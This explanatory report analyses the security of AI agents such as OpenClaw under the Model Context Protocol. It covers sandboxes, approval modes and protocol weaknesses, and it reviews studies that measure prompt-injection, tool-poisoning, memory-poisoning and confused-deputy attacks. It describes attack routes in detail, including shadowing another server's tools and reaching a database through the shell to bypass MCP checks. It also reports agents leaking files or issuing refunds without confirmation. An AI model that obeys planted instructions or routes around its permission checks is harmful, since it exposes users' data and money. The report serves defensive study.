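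The permissions usually extend to keys and passwords in the user's home folder. According to OpenClaw's sandbox documentation, when a user lets a sandboxed agent see extra folders, OpenClaw blocks common credential locations by default. These include `~/.ssh`, which holds keys for logging in to other computers, and `~/.aws`, which holds access keys for Amazon's cloud. Without the sandbox, a shell command can usually read both.

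Browser data is somewhat better protected. Browsers encrypt some saved passwords and cookies, but a program running under the same user account can often have the operating system decrypt them. macOS prompts the user before a program opens certain folders for the first time, though the user may grant that access once during setup. An agent that controls a signed-in browser can use the signed-in accounts without reading the stored data.

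File permissions offer little protection against a local agent. OpenClaw recommends that only the user's account be able to read its settings, which keeps out other people with accounts on the computer, but the agent's commands run under that same account. Full-disk encryption protects a stolen laptop while it is switched off, but once the user has logged in, the agent's commands can read the files just as the user can.

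### A database query that never touches MCP

PostgreSQL comes with a command-line program called `psql`. Developers often save their database password in a file that `psql` reads automatically. In step 4, the model could therefore ask for this command:

```bash
psql -d billing -c "SELECT customer, reason FROM renewals WHERE status = 'failed'"
```

The developer gets the same kind of answer as in the MCP example, but there is no MCP server to check the input, leave a tool off its list or ask before a deletion. If the company filters MCP requests by the tool name in their headers, the filter never receives this query. PostgreSQL may log it, but under the developer's username, as if the developer had typed it.

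Only the database's own permissions still apply. The read-only role `renewals_reader` would stop a deletion only if the saved password belongs to that role. The billing server logs in with that role, but the developer's own login may well have permission to change tables. An agent restricted to reading through MCP could then delete the same records through the shell.

The company could close this route by keeping database passwords off laptops and having the database accept connections only from the central billing server. The agent would then have to go through MCP, and the company would need to protect the MCP access token. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* shows that OpenClaw keeps these tokens in a database file in its own folder. A shell command that could read and use such a token could call the billing server directly, without any approval prompt in OpenClaw, though the server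 would still enforce the token's limits.

OpenClaw's own tool settings have the same problem. According to OpenClaw's *Policy as code*, they filter tools by name and not by effect. If a user turns off the tool for writing files but leaves `exec` on, the agent can still write files with a shell command.

### Approval prompts and allowlists

An allowlist names commands that can run without an approval prompt. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes five modes for commands that run outside the sandbox:

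| Mode | What happens to a command |
|---|---|
| `deny` | OpenClaw blocks it. |
| `allowlist` | It runs only if it is on the list. |
| `ask` | It runs if it is on the list; otherwise OpenClaw asks the user. |
| `auto` | It runs if it is on the list; otherwise an automatic reviewer allows it once, refuses it or asks the user. |
| `full` | It runs, ordinarily without a prompt. |

The default is `full`. OpenClaw's *Permission modes* nevertheless recommends `auto` for coding agents that need useful access to the computer.

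When a user approves a command, OpenClaw ties the approval to the command's exact text, folder and environment. If the command runs a script, OpenClaw also tries to check that the script hasn't changed since the approval, to keep a harmless script from being swapped for another. The check covers only one file, and the documentation calls it "best-effort". A Python script can load code from several other files, and the user may not have read any of them.

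Allowlists work best for programs that can do little harm. An entry for `rg`, which searches text, is much safer than one for `psql`, which can run any query the database login permits. OpenClaw can restrict an entry to certain arguments, so a user could allow one Python script but no others, unless another entry allows Python in general. Users can also tell OpenClaw to allow any program that an installed skill refers to. This reduces approval prompts, but installing a skill can then add programs to the allowlist.

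Approvals for MCP tools work separately and can be broader. When OpenAI's Codex agent runs inside OpenClaw, the user can choose to always allow one tool from one server, whatever the inputs. If the developer did this for `query_billing`, approving one harmless `SELECT` would also approve every later query.

During a scheduled run, the user may be asleep when an approval prompt appears. If the user has turned prompts on and no approval app is connected, OpenClaw refuses the command. The user can instead approve a command permanently for one scheduled job, but a later run needs new approval if the command, folder or environment differs by even one byte. Permanent approval therefore suits a nightly backup better than an agent that writes a new query each time.

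### Sandboxes, separate accounts and separate machines

A sandbox limits what an agent's commands can reach without relying on someone to approve each one. OpenClaw's sandbox normally uses Docker, which runs programs in containers. A container has its own view of the file system but shares the operating system's core with the rest of the computer. By default, OpenClaw's containers have no network connection and can't change their system files, and the agent sees an empty working folder instead of the user's. OpenClaw describes the sandbox as "not a perfect security boundary", but one that materially limits access.

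In the billing example, the `psql` command would fail inside this container because it would have neither the saved password nor a connection to the database. If the developer added the connection and the password for `renewals_reader`, the agent could read the renewals but still couldn't reach the developer's SSH keys. A sandbox thus requires the user to decide what a task needs, while running the agent under an ordinary user account does not.

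Users can sandbox every conversation or all except the agent's main one. Leaving out the main conversation makes sense if the user mainly distrusts other people in group chats, but the sandbox then gives no protection when the user asks the agent in that conversation to read a stranger's email. The Gateway always stays outside the sandbox, along with its messaging connections and credentials. An optional setting lets chosen commands run outside it too.

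A simpler option is to run the agent under a separate user account on the same computer, so the operating system can stop its commands from opening the developer's private files. For agents that a company's staff share, OpenClaw advises using a dedicated machine, virtual machine or container, with its own user account and browser profile, and keeping personal Apple and Google accounts and password managers off it. A virtual machine is generally harder for a program to escape than a container because it runs its own operating system.

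Some early users seem to have gone further and bought a separate computer. Kaspersky blames the craze for a shortage of Mac minis in several US shops. A separate Mac keeps the agent away from the files on its owner's laptop, but if the owner signs in to their usual email and cloud storage on the Mac, the agent can still reach those accounts. Similarly, a sandboxed agent that is allowed to send email can still send the wrong email.

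### What OpenClaw turns on by default

Version 2.0 left the sandbox off, as TechSpot reported. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, documentation written after the release, confirms this. It describes the standard installation as a personal assistant for one trusted operator, whose commands run on the computer without prompts. Prompts and sandboxing are separate settings, so turning on one doesn't turn on the other.

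OpenClaw 2.0 does not necessarily store all its secrets unencrypted. Before the release, the OpenClaw project told users that they could still keep passwords as readable text in the settings ("plaintext still works"). The safer alternative, called SecretRefs, was optional for each password. With a SecretRef, the settings file contains only a pointer to an environment variable, another file or a password manager, and the Gateway loads the password into memory when it starts. Version 2.0 added an optional connection to the password manager 1Password, and it masks the passwords users enter to keep them out of the chat history and the model's input. The project also lists "encrypted secrets payloads" among the contents of OpenClaw's folder.

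Encryption only partly protects secrets. If a SecretRef points to another file that the agent can read, the agent can still open it with a shell command. OpenClaw therefore warns that SecretRefs don't isolate the agent from passwords elsewhere on the disk, including those in old backups and copied settings. It currently advises users to assume that anything in OpenClaw's folder may contain secrets or private data.

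OpenClaw is stricter about who may give the agent orders. On a regular installation, only programs on the same computer can connect to the Gateway. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, most chat channels require pairing, and group chats need permission. The main exception is the project's ready-made container images, which by default accept connections from outside the container. A user who runs the whole Gateway in a container for safety therefore has to be more careful about the network, although the Gateway refuses such connections unless some form of authentication is set up.

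These defaults suit an owner who gives the agent only material they trust. They are less suitable for an agent that reads incoming email or arbitrary web pages, because the sender checks don't apply to that text and the agent can run commands in response to it without an approval prompt or sandbox.

### How other agents draw the boundary

Codex, OpenAI's open-source coding agent, has separate settings for what the agent can touch and when it must ask, according to teaching slides from UT Austin. The first ranges from read-only access, through writing in the project folder, to full access. The second can require approval for untrusted commands, let the agent decide when to request approval, or turn prompts off. A user could turn prompts off but limit writing to the project folder, so that the agent works without interruption but can't change files elsewhere. Turning prompts off and granting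 full access would come close to OpenClaw's default.

Goose, another open-source agent, also enforces its approvals in program code, according to OpenClaw's *Policy as code*. Such code can hold back a command until the user answers, even if the model ignores a prompt instruction such as "ask before deleting anything", although the user can still approve a bad command.

Hermes, a self-hosted alternative to OpenClaw, can run shell commands, file operations and Python code in a separate environment while its main process stays outside. OpenClaw's sandbox works the same way. In both, what the code in the separate environment can reach depends on the folders, network access and credentials the user provides.

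A sandbox around the agent's shell may also fail to cover MCP servers. Claude Code has an optional sandbox that restricts the files and network its shell commands can reach, but Anthropic notes that it doesn't cover MCP servers or the agent's other built-in tools. A sandboxed command might therefore fail to read a file that a local MCP server, running under the user's account, could open and return. When Codex runs inside OpenClaw with the sandbox on, OpenClaw avoids this by normally disabling the user's MCP servers for that turn. Anthropic's solution is to run all of Claude Code inside one boundary, such as a container, so that the same limits apply to its shell and the MCP servers it starts.

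## What analysis of the designs predicts

The MCP specification and the code of agents like OpenClaw are public, so an analyst can work out, without attacking anything, what a malicious server, customer or email sender could achieve. Most of the attacks predicted this way don't depend on a programming error and can work even when the host, the client and the honest servers all follow the specification.

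### Attacks through a tool's description

Suppose the developer wants to see the failed renewals in euros and connects a second MCP server, a free currency converter published by a stranger. The host now gives the model the converter's description along with the one for `query_billing`. If the converter's description contains an instruction aimed at the model, this is tool poisoning, or prompt injection through a tool's own description. Unlike a planted email, which has no effect until the agent reads it, a poisoned description reaches the model whenever the host offers the tool, even if the model never calls it. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) contrasts MCP, where ordinary language influences which tool the model picks and what inputs it supplies, with conventional programming interfaces, which are typically fixed and checked by machine.

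Even if the converter is harmless when the developer approves it, its publisher can swap in a poisoned description later, because the specification allows a server's tool list to change over time. Security researchers call this a rug pull. In the Model Context Protocol's message flow for tools, the client fetches the new list after being notified of a change, with no step for the user to approve it again. A host can add that step by storing a fingerprint of the approved description and asking the user to approve any change. But the fingerprint doesn't cover the converter's code, so a remote converter could start recording the amounts it receives without changing its description. Because the list may vary with the caller's token, a malicious server could also show a reviewer a clean description and the developer a poisoned one.

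In tool shadowing, text from one server influences how the model uses another server's tools. The converter's description might include instructions for using `query_billing`. The model then sends the legitimate billing server a query influenced by the converter's publisher. The billing server's log shows an ordinary request from an authorised client, and the converter may never have received a call. Adding a prefix to each tool's name prevents mix-ups between tools with the same name but not shadowing, because the model still reads both descriptions.

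*Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from a security laboratory at the Chinese company Tencent, states that this class of attack has no analogue in traditional software. That seems too strong for the rug pull, since browser extensions have also turned malicious in an update. The new feature is that the harmful part can be a sentence, which a scanner looking for malicious code may miss.

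These attacks matter most when the malicious server has little access of its own. A local converter that runs under the developer's account without a sandbox can open the developer's files directly, so it doesn't need to mislead a model. The publisher of a remote converter normally receives only what the client sends, but can use poisoned text to reach the developer's other tools.

### Two kinds of confused deputy

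A confused deputy uses its own legitimate permissions for someone who lacks them. The OAuth form affects MCP proxy servers, which offer tools that depend on another company's service. Suppose the billing server also gives agents access to the company's payment processor. According to the Model Context Protocol security guide, the attack is possible only if four conditions all hold:

- The billing server presents the same client identity to the processor, whichever AI application is calling.
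- The billing server lets new clients register themselves.
- The processor's authorization server stores a cookie in the developer's browser after the first approval.
- The billing server doesn't ask for the developer's consent separately for each client.

An attacker can then register a client and lure the developer into opening a link. The authorization server finds the cookie and skips its consent screen, and the attacker gains access to the processor in the developer's name. The billing server can prevent this by recording which clients each user has approved and showing its own consent page for any new one. The July 2026 version deprecated the self-registration method that this attack relies on, but servers that still support it remain exposed.

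In the prompt-injection form of the confused deputy problem, the agent is the deputy. For example, a customer enters an instruction as their company name, and the agent follows it with the developer's permissions. OAuth doesn't catch this because the developer approved the client, and the token is valid and meant for this server.

The two forms therefore need different fixes. The proxy does not keep track of which client the developer approved, which software can fix by recording the approved client and checking later requests against that record. A similar check would not work for the agent, which mistakes the customer's wishes for the developer's, because no field in an MCP message shows whose wishes led to a tool call.

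### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

A widely used argument, which Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta" in 2025, holds that an agent is dangerous when it combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Written out in full, it has five premises:

1. The agent can read data that an attacker isn't entitled to see.
2. Text written by the attacker can reach the model.
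3. The model sometimes follows such text as an instruction.
4. The agent can do something that passes data to the attacker.
5. Nothing outside the model reliably stops the private data from leaving this way.

If all five conditions are true, the attacker can sometimes get the data. The popular version leaves out the third and fifth, probably because most agents today meet them.

The billing agent satisfies all five conditions if the developer also gives it an email tool. It can read the renewals, customers write their own company names, and the email tool lets it send what it reads to any address. Removing the conditions one at a time shows how much each removal achieves.

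**Without private data.** The database administrator could restrict the agent to a table of public product reviews. Instructions planted in the reviews could still make the agent send unwanted emails, but those emails couldn't contain confidential data from the database. The agent also couldn't answer the question about renewals. If it has shell access to the developer's laptop, it can still read private data, such as the SSH keys and tax returns stored there.

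The administrator could keep untrusted text away from the agent by limiting which columns it can read. PostgreSQL can restrict a role to certain columns, so the agent could be allowed to read only customer numbers and fixed codes such as `card_expired`, which customers can't edit. A small program could put the names back after the model has finished, so the developer still gets a useful answer. This is probably the easiest fix for the billing example, but it works only while the agent reads no other text from strangers. Connecting the currency converter would introduce such text through its description.

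Removing the email tool doesn't stop data from leaving if the converter stays, because the converter's publisher receives whatever inputs the model sends it. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) describes this route, in which an attacker who controls one server uses that server's own channel to obtain data from another. Data could also leave through the database if the agent could write it to a field that customers see on their account page. The `renewals_reader` role prevents this because it can't write anything.

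Better training can make the third premise true less often, but nobody can yet rule it out. The fifth premise is false if the host shows the developer each email's recipient and full text before sending it and the developer reads them.

The argument covers only disclosure. Destroying data requires only the attacker's text, a model that follows it and permission to delete. An agent with `delete_renewals` and no route to the outside world could still wipe the table. An agent can also leak data without an attacker, for example by mistakenly emailing one customer's details to another.

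The conditions often come from different servers. One supplies the renewals, another reads support tickets and a third sends email. Each server may look reasonably safe to its author, who can't know what else the user has connected.

### Three weaknesses claimed in the protocol

Maloyan and Namiot criticise MCP itself over this problem. They claim that its specification has three weaknesses that affect every program that follows it. Their paper appeared in January 2026 but analyses what they call version 1.0 of December 2024. MCP versions are named by date, and the one in force that month was from 5 November 2024. The maintainers had revised the specification three times before the paper appeared, and revised it again in July 2026.

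The first claim is that servers don't have to prove their capabilities. A server declares what it supports, and the client has no independent authority to check this with. Maloyan and Namiot add that a server could claim only to offer data and later start sending prompts to the host's model. This example is weak because it relies on sampling, a feature that clients declare. Van Gent's *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* (2026), the proposal behind the July deprecations, lists sampling among the client capabilities. Clients now state their capabilities with every request, and a server must not ask for anything the client hasn't declared.

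The broader claim still holds because, although Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) introduced a way for clients to ask a server about its capabilities and identity at any time, the answer still comes from the server alone. It is less clear how much proof would help. Maloyan and Namiot propose certificates that list capabilities such as "tools", which would establish that the converter may offer tools but not that their descriptions are honest. Certificates would be more useful against impostors with nearly the same name as a popular server. Users would benefit from that help, since 73% of the 127 installation guides the two researchers surveyed told them to run code directly from GitHub without checking its integrity.

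The second claim concerns sampling, which lets a server write a prompt for the host's model. The server can give the prompt the role "user", as if the person using the host had written it. Maloyan and Namiot found no visual indicator for such prompts in Claude Desktop, Cursor or Continue. Van Gent agrees that sampling can enable prompt injection and data theft, although the main reasons given for deprecating it are its complexity and low adoption. Few clients supported sampling, which limited how many users the weakness could affect.

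The July version reduces this weakness but doesn't remove it. A server can now send a prompt only in its reply to a request from the client, such as a tool call, so the host can tell which server the prompt came from. But the prompt can still have the role "user", and a host can repeat the old mistake by passing it on unmarked. Under Van Gent's proposal, every version released within a year of the July one must still include sampling. Clients and servers that support older versions can also keep using the old method with each other.

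The third claim is that trust spreads between servers. Text from every server goes into the same model input, so a reply from the converter can cause a call to the billing server, and the protocol defines no boundary between them. This claim holds as fully as it did in January. The removal of sessions does not affect it, because a session linked one client to one server, and the host is what combines text from different servers.

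Maloyan and Namiot accept that the mixing is deliberate. A user may want the agent to read a configuration file through one server and then query a database through another, which strict isolation would prevent. They argue that such flows should require the user's consent, but it's less clear that this requires a change to the protocol. They call for a protocol-level remedy, yet they tested their own extension, ATTESTMCP, as an addition to the client. A host could likewise ask the user before passing data from one server to another and still follow the present specification.

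### New concerns about the July 2026 version

Akamai published its analysis on 25 June (SiliconANGLE, *New MCP specification kills old risks but opens fresh attack surfaces*, 2026), about a month before the final specification. In *The New MCP Specification*, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri credit the redesign with ending session hijacking and unsolicited prompts from servers. Their concerns are mostly about what replaced the old features, and several depend on whether developers follow rules in the final text.

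Clients now hold information that servers used to keep. An attacker who alters this information, or guesses the handle for another user's unfinished task, might take over the task or read another customer's data. The final specification addresses the risk of alteration by requiring servers to protect `requestState` cryptographically, unless tampering could at worst make the request fail.

Handles are harder to keep private than the old session IDs because the model sees handles and never saw the IDs. People may paste part of a conversation, including a handle, into a Jira ticket or a Slack message, as Pik (2026) points out in *New MCP Spec Opens Three New Attack Surfaces. Security, Get Ready*. An attacker could also plant their own handle in a tool's reply, so that the user's work goes into something the attacker controls.

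A state handle is a valid credential for whoever obtains it only if the server fails to check who is using it. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) treats handles as valid for any holder. The Model Context Protocol security guide, however, says that servers "MUST NOT treat possession of a state handle as authentication", and recommends tying each handle to a verified user. A server that does this will reject a handle copied from a ticket. It will also reject one that an attacker planted, because that handle belongs to the attacker and not to the user presenting it.

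The `_meta` block raises a similar problem. Clients can add their own information to it and nobody signs it, so Zavodchik and colleagues warn that a server could give a caller administrator rights just because the caller claimed in the block to have them.

Servers now have to reject requests whose headers don't match their body, but a request can pass this check and still be harmful. Suppose a tool takes a customer's account number and copies it into a header for routing. If a prompt injection makes the model choose the wrong customer, the header and body will both contain the wrong number. The Model Context Protocol proposal for these headers therefore requires an independent check that the user is allowed to access that account.

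Copying inputs into headers can also disclose them. If the billing server's author copied the SQL query into a header, a customer's name in the query could end up in the logs of every load balancer and gateway that handles the request. The specification advises against copying passwords or personal data into headers. It also has clients encode unusual characters, but anyone can reverse that encoding.

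The third concern involves MCP Apps, the extension that lets a server display an interactive panel inside the AI application. The billing server might use one to show the failed renewals. If the panel's author forgot to treat company names as plain text, a customer could enter code as its company name, and the code would run when the developer opened the panel. Web developers call this stored cross-site scripting. The host runs the panel in an isolated frame that should keep the code away from the rest of the application. Zavodchik and colleagues note that the code could still steal the data shown in the panel or trick the developer with a false message.

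In that case, the customer is hostile and the server is honest, but Pik describes a malicious server whose panel imitates the code editor's own login prompt to collect passwords. The original Model Context Protocol (2025) proposal for these panels included four safeguards: the isolated frame, page templates that the host can review in advance, messages that it can log, and the option to require the user's consent before a panel calls a tool. These restrict what the panel can do but don't help the developer recognise a fake login form. A host could help by drawing a border with the server's name around every panel.

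Pik also argues that by deprecating Roots, the protocol "lost its one structural enforcement point" for limiting which files an agent can reach. Van Gent contradicts this, describing Roots as informational guidance that servers were never required to follow, so a malicious server could always ignore it. Limits on file access still have to come from a sandbox or the operating system.

### Where each threat can be stopped

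Rostamzadeh and colleagues sort attacks by who can prevent them. They divide an MCP system into six layers: the model's provider, the host, the client, the server, the network transport, and the registries and supply chain. For each attack, the primary defence belongs at the earliest point where someone has enough information and authority to prevent it. A secondary defence contains the damage if the primary one fails.

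Applying this rule to the threats above gives roughly the following placements, which are inferences from the definitions and not Rostamzadeh and colleagues' own list:

| Threat | Earliest workable defence | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | Registry reviews descriptions before listing a server | Host limits what the agent can do |
| Description changed after approval | Client compares it with the approved text | Registry removes the server |
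| Tool shadowing | Host controls what passes between servers | Targeted server enforces narrow permissions |
| Confused deputy, OAuth form | Proxy server asks for consent for each client | Other company's authorization server asks again |
| Confused deputy, prompt-injection form | Host requires approval or uses a sandbox | Server offers narrow tools and uses restricted database roles |
| Stolen or guessed handle | Server checks who owns it | Host keeps handles out of shared transcripts |
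| Headers that contradict the body | Server rejects the request | Gateway refuses older protocol versions |
| Deceptive panel | Host isolates and labels it | Registry reviews its template |

The host appears so often because it receives text from every server and can block an action before it happens. Yet according to Rostamzadeh and colleagues, existing defences concentrate on individual tools and leave persistent gaps at the host, the transport and the supply chain. A registry's review does not protect a user who installs a server from a link, and it may miss what a remote server sends after approval. In those cases, the host also has to defend against tool poisoning.

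Companies that sell security products tend to recommend defences where their own products run. Pik's employer, Backslash, sells software that runs on employees' computers, and Pik argues that network gateways can't inspect handles. This is correct for a stdio server, whose messages never cross the network, but a gateway that decrypts web requests to a remote server can read the handle, which is an ordinary tool input. Akamai, which runs a large network, recommends stopping attacks before they reach a company's own systems. Neither approach would catch every attack in the table. When OpenClaw queries the database through its shell, only the host, the operating system and the database can stop a harmful query.

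Rostamzadeh and colleagues assigned the defences without regard to how often attacks occur or succeed, so the number of threats placed at the host doesn't mean that most real attacks happen there. Those figures can't be worked out from the specification. The argument about private data holds whether the model follows one planted instruction in three or one in a million, although a company would treat the two cases very differently. The loss also depends on what the renewals table contains and whether anyone wants it. Yang and colleagues consider weaknesses in how an agent responds to attempts to mislead it to be visible only at runtime, through interaction with the agent.

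## What controlled tests of attacks and defences found

Controlled tests measure how often the attacks predicted from the designs succeed. Researchers carry out an attack themselves and record what the agent does. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attack reached its stated goal. These goals vary greatly between experiments. One requires a refund that the payment service confirms, while another requires only a call to a particular skill, so a rate of 60% in one paper may describe less harm than 10% in another.

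### Four poisoned tools in seven applications

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, tested tool poisoning on seven applications in November 2025. They ran a malicious MCP server on their own machine, connected each application to it and made an ordinary request, such as adding two numbers. The four poisoned tools were designed to make the model read secret files, log the user's activity, show a disguised link, or download and run a script. A result is "unsafe" if the attack completed undetected, "partial" if it ran with warnings or limits, and "safe" if the application prevented it.

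| Application | Secret files | Activity log | Disguised link | Remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | safe | partial | safe | safe |
| Cursor | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| Cline | safe | safe | safe | unsafe |
| Continue | safe | safe | partial | safe |
| Gemini CLI | partial | safe | safe | safe |
| Claude Code | partial | safe | safe | safe |
| Langflow | partial | partial | safe | partial |

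Of the 28 combinations, 16 were safe, 7 partial and 5 unsafe. Five applications accepted tool descriptions without any automated check, and the other two checked them only partly. Many of the safe results came from the model declining to cooperate, but Gemini CLI and Claude Code passed the link test because they run in a terminal and couldn't produce the link.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the application matters more than the model because, they say, every application except Gemini CLI ran the same model. But their list of versions shows that Cursor used several models under its default setting and Langflow used an older Claude model. Cursor's four failures could therefore come from the application, the model or both. The remote-script test is also hard to interpret, because Cursor and Cline ran the script "when explicitly instructed", which may mean that the user asked for it. The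 table gives only one verdict per combination, so it shows which attacks can work but not how often. The tested versions are also now a year old.

### Poisoning a live OpenClaw agent

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini connected to Gmail, the payment service Stripe in test mode, and a folder of files. They chose 12 harmful outcomes. Six were leaks, such as emailing out a passport scan, and six were actions that are hard to reverse, such as refunding every recent charge. They tested four models on 88 cases each, 12 without poisoning and 76 with it, and ran the whole set five times.

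Most attacks had two stages. The researchers first altered something that OpenClaw keeps between conversations, then made a request in a new conversation that triggered the harmful action. They poisoned the agent's knowledge (mostly facts in its memory file), its identity (the files that describe its owner and its rules) or its capabilities (its skills). They counted an attack as successful only if the agent went ahead without asking for confirmation.

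| What the testers poisoned | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | 26.7% | 36.7% | 25.0% |
| Knowledge | 44.2% | 89.2% | 83.3% | 80.8% |
| Identity | 33.1% | 85.4% | 75.4% | 63.1% |
| Capabilities | 55.4% | 88.5% | 71.5% | 57.7% |

The first row shows how often the agent did something harmful without any poisoning, because the request was risky and the agent didn't check. It covers only 12 cases per model, so one case changes a model's rate by about eight percentage points.

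The capabilities row combines two different attacks. When the harmful instruction was text in a skill's description, Opus 4.6 acted on it in 3.3% of attempts and Sonnet 4.5 in 75%. When the harmful code was in a script that came with the skill, both models ran the script every time. GPT-5.4 ran it in 77.1% of attempts, because it occasionally read the script first and refused.

The experiment's main weakness is that its rates describe only what happens after malicious content has reached the agent. The testers sent their prompts over Telegram, as the owner would, and installed the malicious skills themselves. OpenClaw's pairing check normally keeps strangers off that channel, so an outsider would first have to get the content in through an email, a web page or a skill that the owner chose to install.

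*AutoRedClaw* (2026), an automated test with 30 cases per file, measured the first stage separately. On OpenClaw, its attacks planted lasting poisoned content in the memory file in 53.3% to 73.3% of cases, depending on the model, and in the personality file in 56.7% to 86.7%.

### Other tests of OpenClaw and its relatives

*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) ran 205 test cases on OpenClaw and five related products: AutoClaw, QClaw, KimiClaw, MaxClaw and ArkClaw. The cases fall into 13 categories that follow the stages of a break-in, from scouting a network to stealing data and disrupting a business. The success rate is how often the agent completed the risky task.

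Scouting succeeded most often, at over 65% on average. But administrators use the same commands to list accounts or find machines on a network, so an agent that runs them for its owner may be doing legitimate work. It is more worrying that QClaw, running on Claude Sonnet 4, completed 85.7% of the tasks that involved obtaining credentials and 80% of those that involved sending data out.

Most of the products ran on different models, so a ranking of them would mix the effect of the model with that of the software around it. However, OpenClaw and KimiClaw both ran on Kimi K2.5, and OpenClaw completed 8.3% of the tasks that involved moving to other machines, while KimiClaw completed 66.7%. The software evidently made a large difference, although the numbers are small. The 205 cases fall into 13 categories, an average of about 16 each, and the two percentages would fit one and eight successes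 out of 12.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Assistant to Double Agent*, built the Personalized Agent Security Bench (PASB) and applied it to OpenClaw with three models from 2024: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini. They took 131 risky skills from OpenClaw's public registry and planted an instruction in the result of the agent's first tool call. The attack counted as a success if the agent then called the skill the instruction named. Without defences, the attack succeeded in 34.2% to 66.8% of trials, depending on the model and the style of attack. PASB also has 160 memory cases, and in those that tried to change an entry in long-term memory, the attacker succeeded 60.4% to 71.5% of the time.

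Calling a skill doesn't necessarily cause harm, since the call might fail or do nothing serious. A bigger problem is that the three models are old, and few people would now choose any of them to run an agent with access to their email.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Most of these experiments used a list of attacks prepared in advance. A real attacker who fails can reword the text and try again, so a low success rate on a fixed list may only mean that the attacks on it were weak.

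Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGrey*, tested this on OpenClaw with software that changes an attack in response to how the agent behaves. Starting from 10 malicious skills, they found a version that worked for all 10 with Kimi K2.5 and for 9 with Opus 4.6. In the live study, Opus 4.6 acted on text planted in a skill's description only 3.3% of the time. That figure is a share of attempts, whereas *VeriGrey* reports the share of skills for which some version eventually worked, which is mostly what an attacker who publishes a skill cares about.

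Human attackers can adapt too. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded, including at least one against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked across 21 of the 41 behaviours tested and on models from several companies, so an attacker can sometimes reuse a strategy on a new target.

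These rates are far below those in the OpenClaw tests. One likely reason is that the contestants could only plant text in material the agent would read, such as an email or a document, while the testers in the live study could message the agent directly. Gray Swan, the company behind the competition, has since made it a recurring event. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists five rounds between January and August 2026.

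### Whether newer models resist better

The most direct evidence on models from mid-2026 comes from a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs and published in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each on the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July. An attack counted as successful if the agent took an action that would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud.

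With an automatic reviewer on, none of the attacks worked against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, while 5.83% worked against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's own reviewer. Without the reviewers, an average of 0.09% worked against the three Claude models and 19.03% worked against GPT-5.6 Sol. The reviewers therefore explain little of the gap between the two companies' models.

None of the 720 attempts succeeded, but they were 72 scenarios run ten times each. With 95% confidence, the true success rate is below about 0.4% if all the attempts were independent, or below about 4% if the ten runs of a scenario always ended the same way. Trajectory Labs withheld the scenarios from Anthropic but had tuned them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so nobody was adapting the attacks to the models under test. OpenAI also updated its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

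Anthropic's own tests support this. Adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against the earlier Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarised the company's safety report. Anthropic also reported that the related Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark, but said its overall resistance to attacks on agents was broadly comparable to that of two earlier models.

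A newer model is not necessarily more resistant to attack than an older one from another company. In the *INFUSE* benchmark (2026), 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average, but the rate was 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview and 33.8% for the much older GPT-4o mini. An injection that fails to steal anything can still stop an agent from finishing its work. Only 8.4% of attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, but the share of its ordinary tasks that it completed fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack.

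How often attacks succeed against a model also depends heavily on the task. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) hid instructions in documents that models used to write compliance paperwork. The attacks worked 10.7% of the time on Sonnet 5, one of the models with a perfect score in July, 55.8% of the time on GPT-4o, and more than 83% of the time on each of three small open models.

The best recent models therefore seem to resist planted text much better than those of a year or two ago. The OpenClaw experiments mostly used GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and other models of that generation or earlier, so their rates for text-based attacks probably overstate the risk to someone running OpenClaw on Opus 5. The improvement would help less against a malicious script that the model never reads.

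### Defences written as instructions

The easiest defence is to tell the agent to be careful. Wang, Tu and colleagues tried this in three ways on Sonnet 4.5, the model that had done worst. Notes in the memory file, such as a reminder that refunds are irreversible, cut the success rate of knowledge attacks from 89.2% to 35.8%. Safety rules in the agent's operating file cut it to 55.0%. GuardianClaw, a security skill with a checklist to go through before any consequential action, did best, with knowledge attacks succeeding 17.5% of the time and identity attacks 9.2%.

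Attacks through skills still succeeded 63.8% of the time, because a checklist for the model doesn't affect a script that runs without the model reading it. GuardianClaw also worked only when the testers loaded it at the start of each conversation. When they only installed it, the agent didn't open it on its own, and knowledge attacks succeeded 71.7% of the time. The tests counted any request for confirmation as a defence, so an agent that asked before every action would have scored perfectly. The rates therefore don't measure how much ordinary work the checklist would interrupt.

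The fourth defence that Wang, Tu and colleagues tested told the agent to propose changes to its memory and identity files and wait for the owner's approval. Averaged over the four models, the share of malicious changes that got through fell from 87.0% to 5.0%. The share of legitimate changes that got through also fell, from 100% to between 0.5% and 13.2%. The researchers describe this as effectively freezing the agent's ability to learn, which seems too strong, because the owner can still approve the waiting changes. For an owner who replies, that may take one extra message per change.

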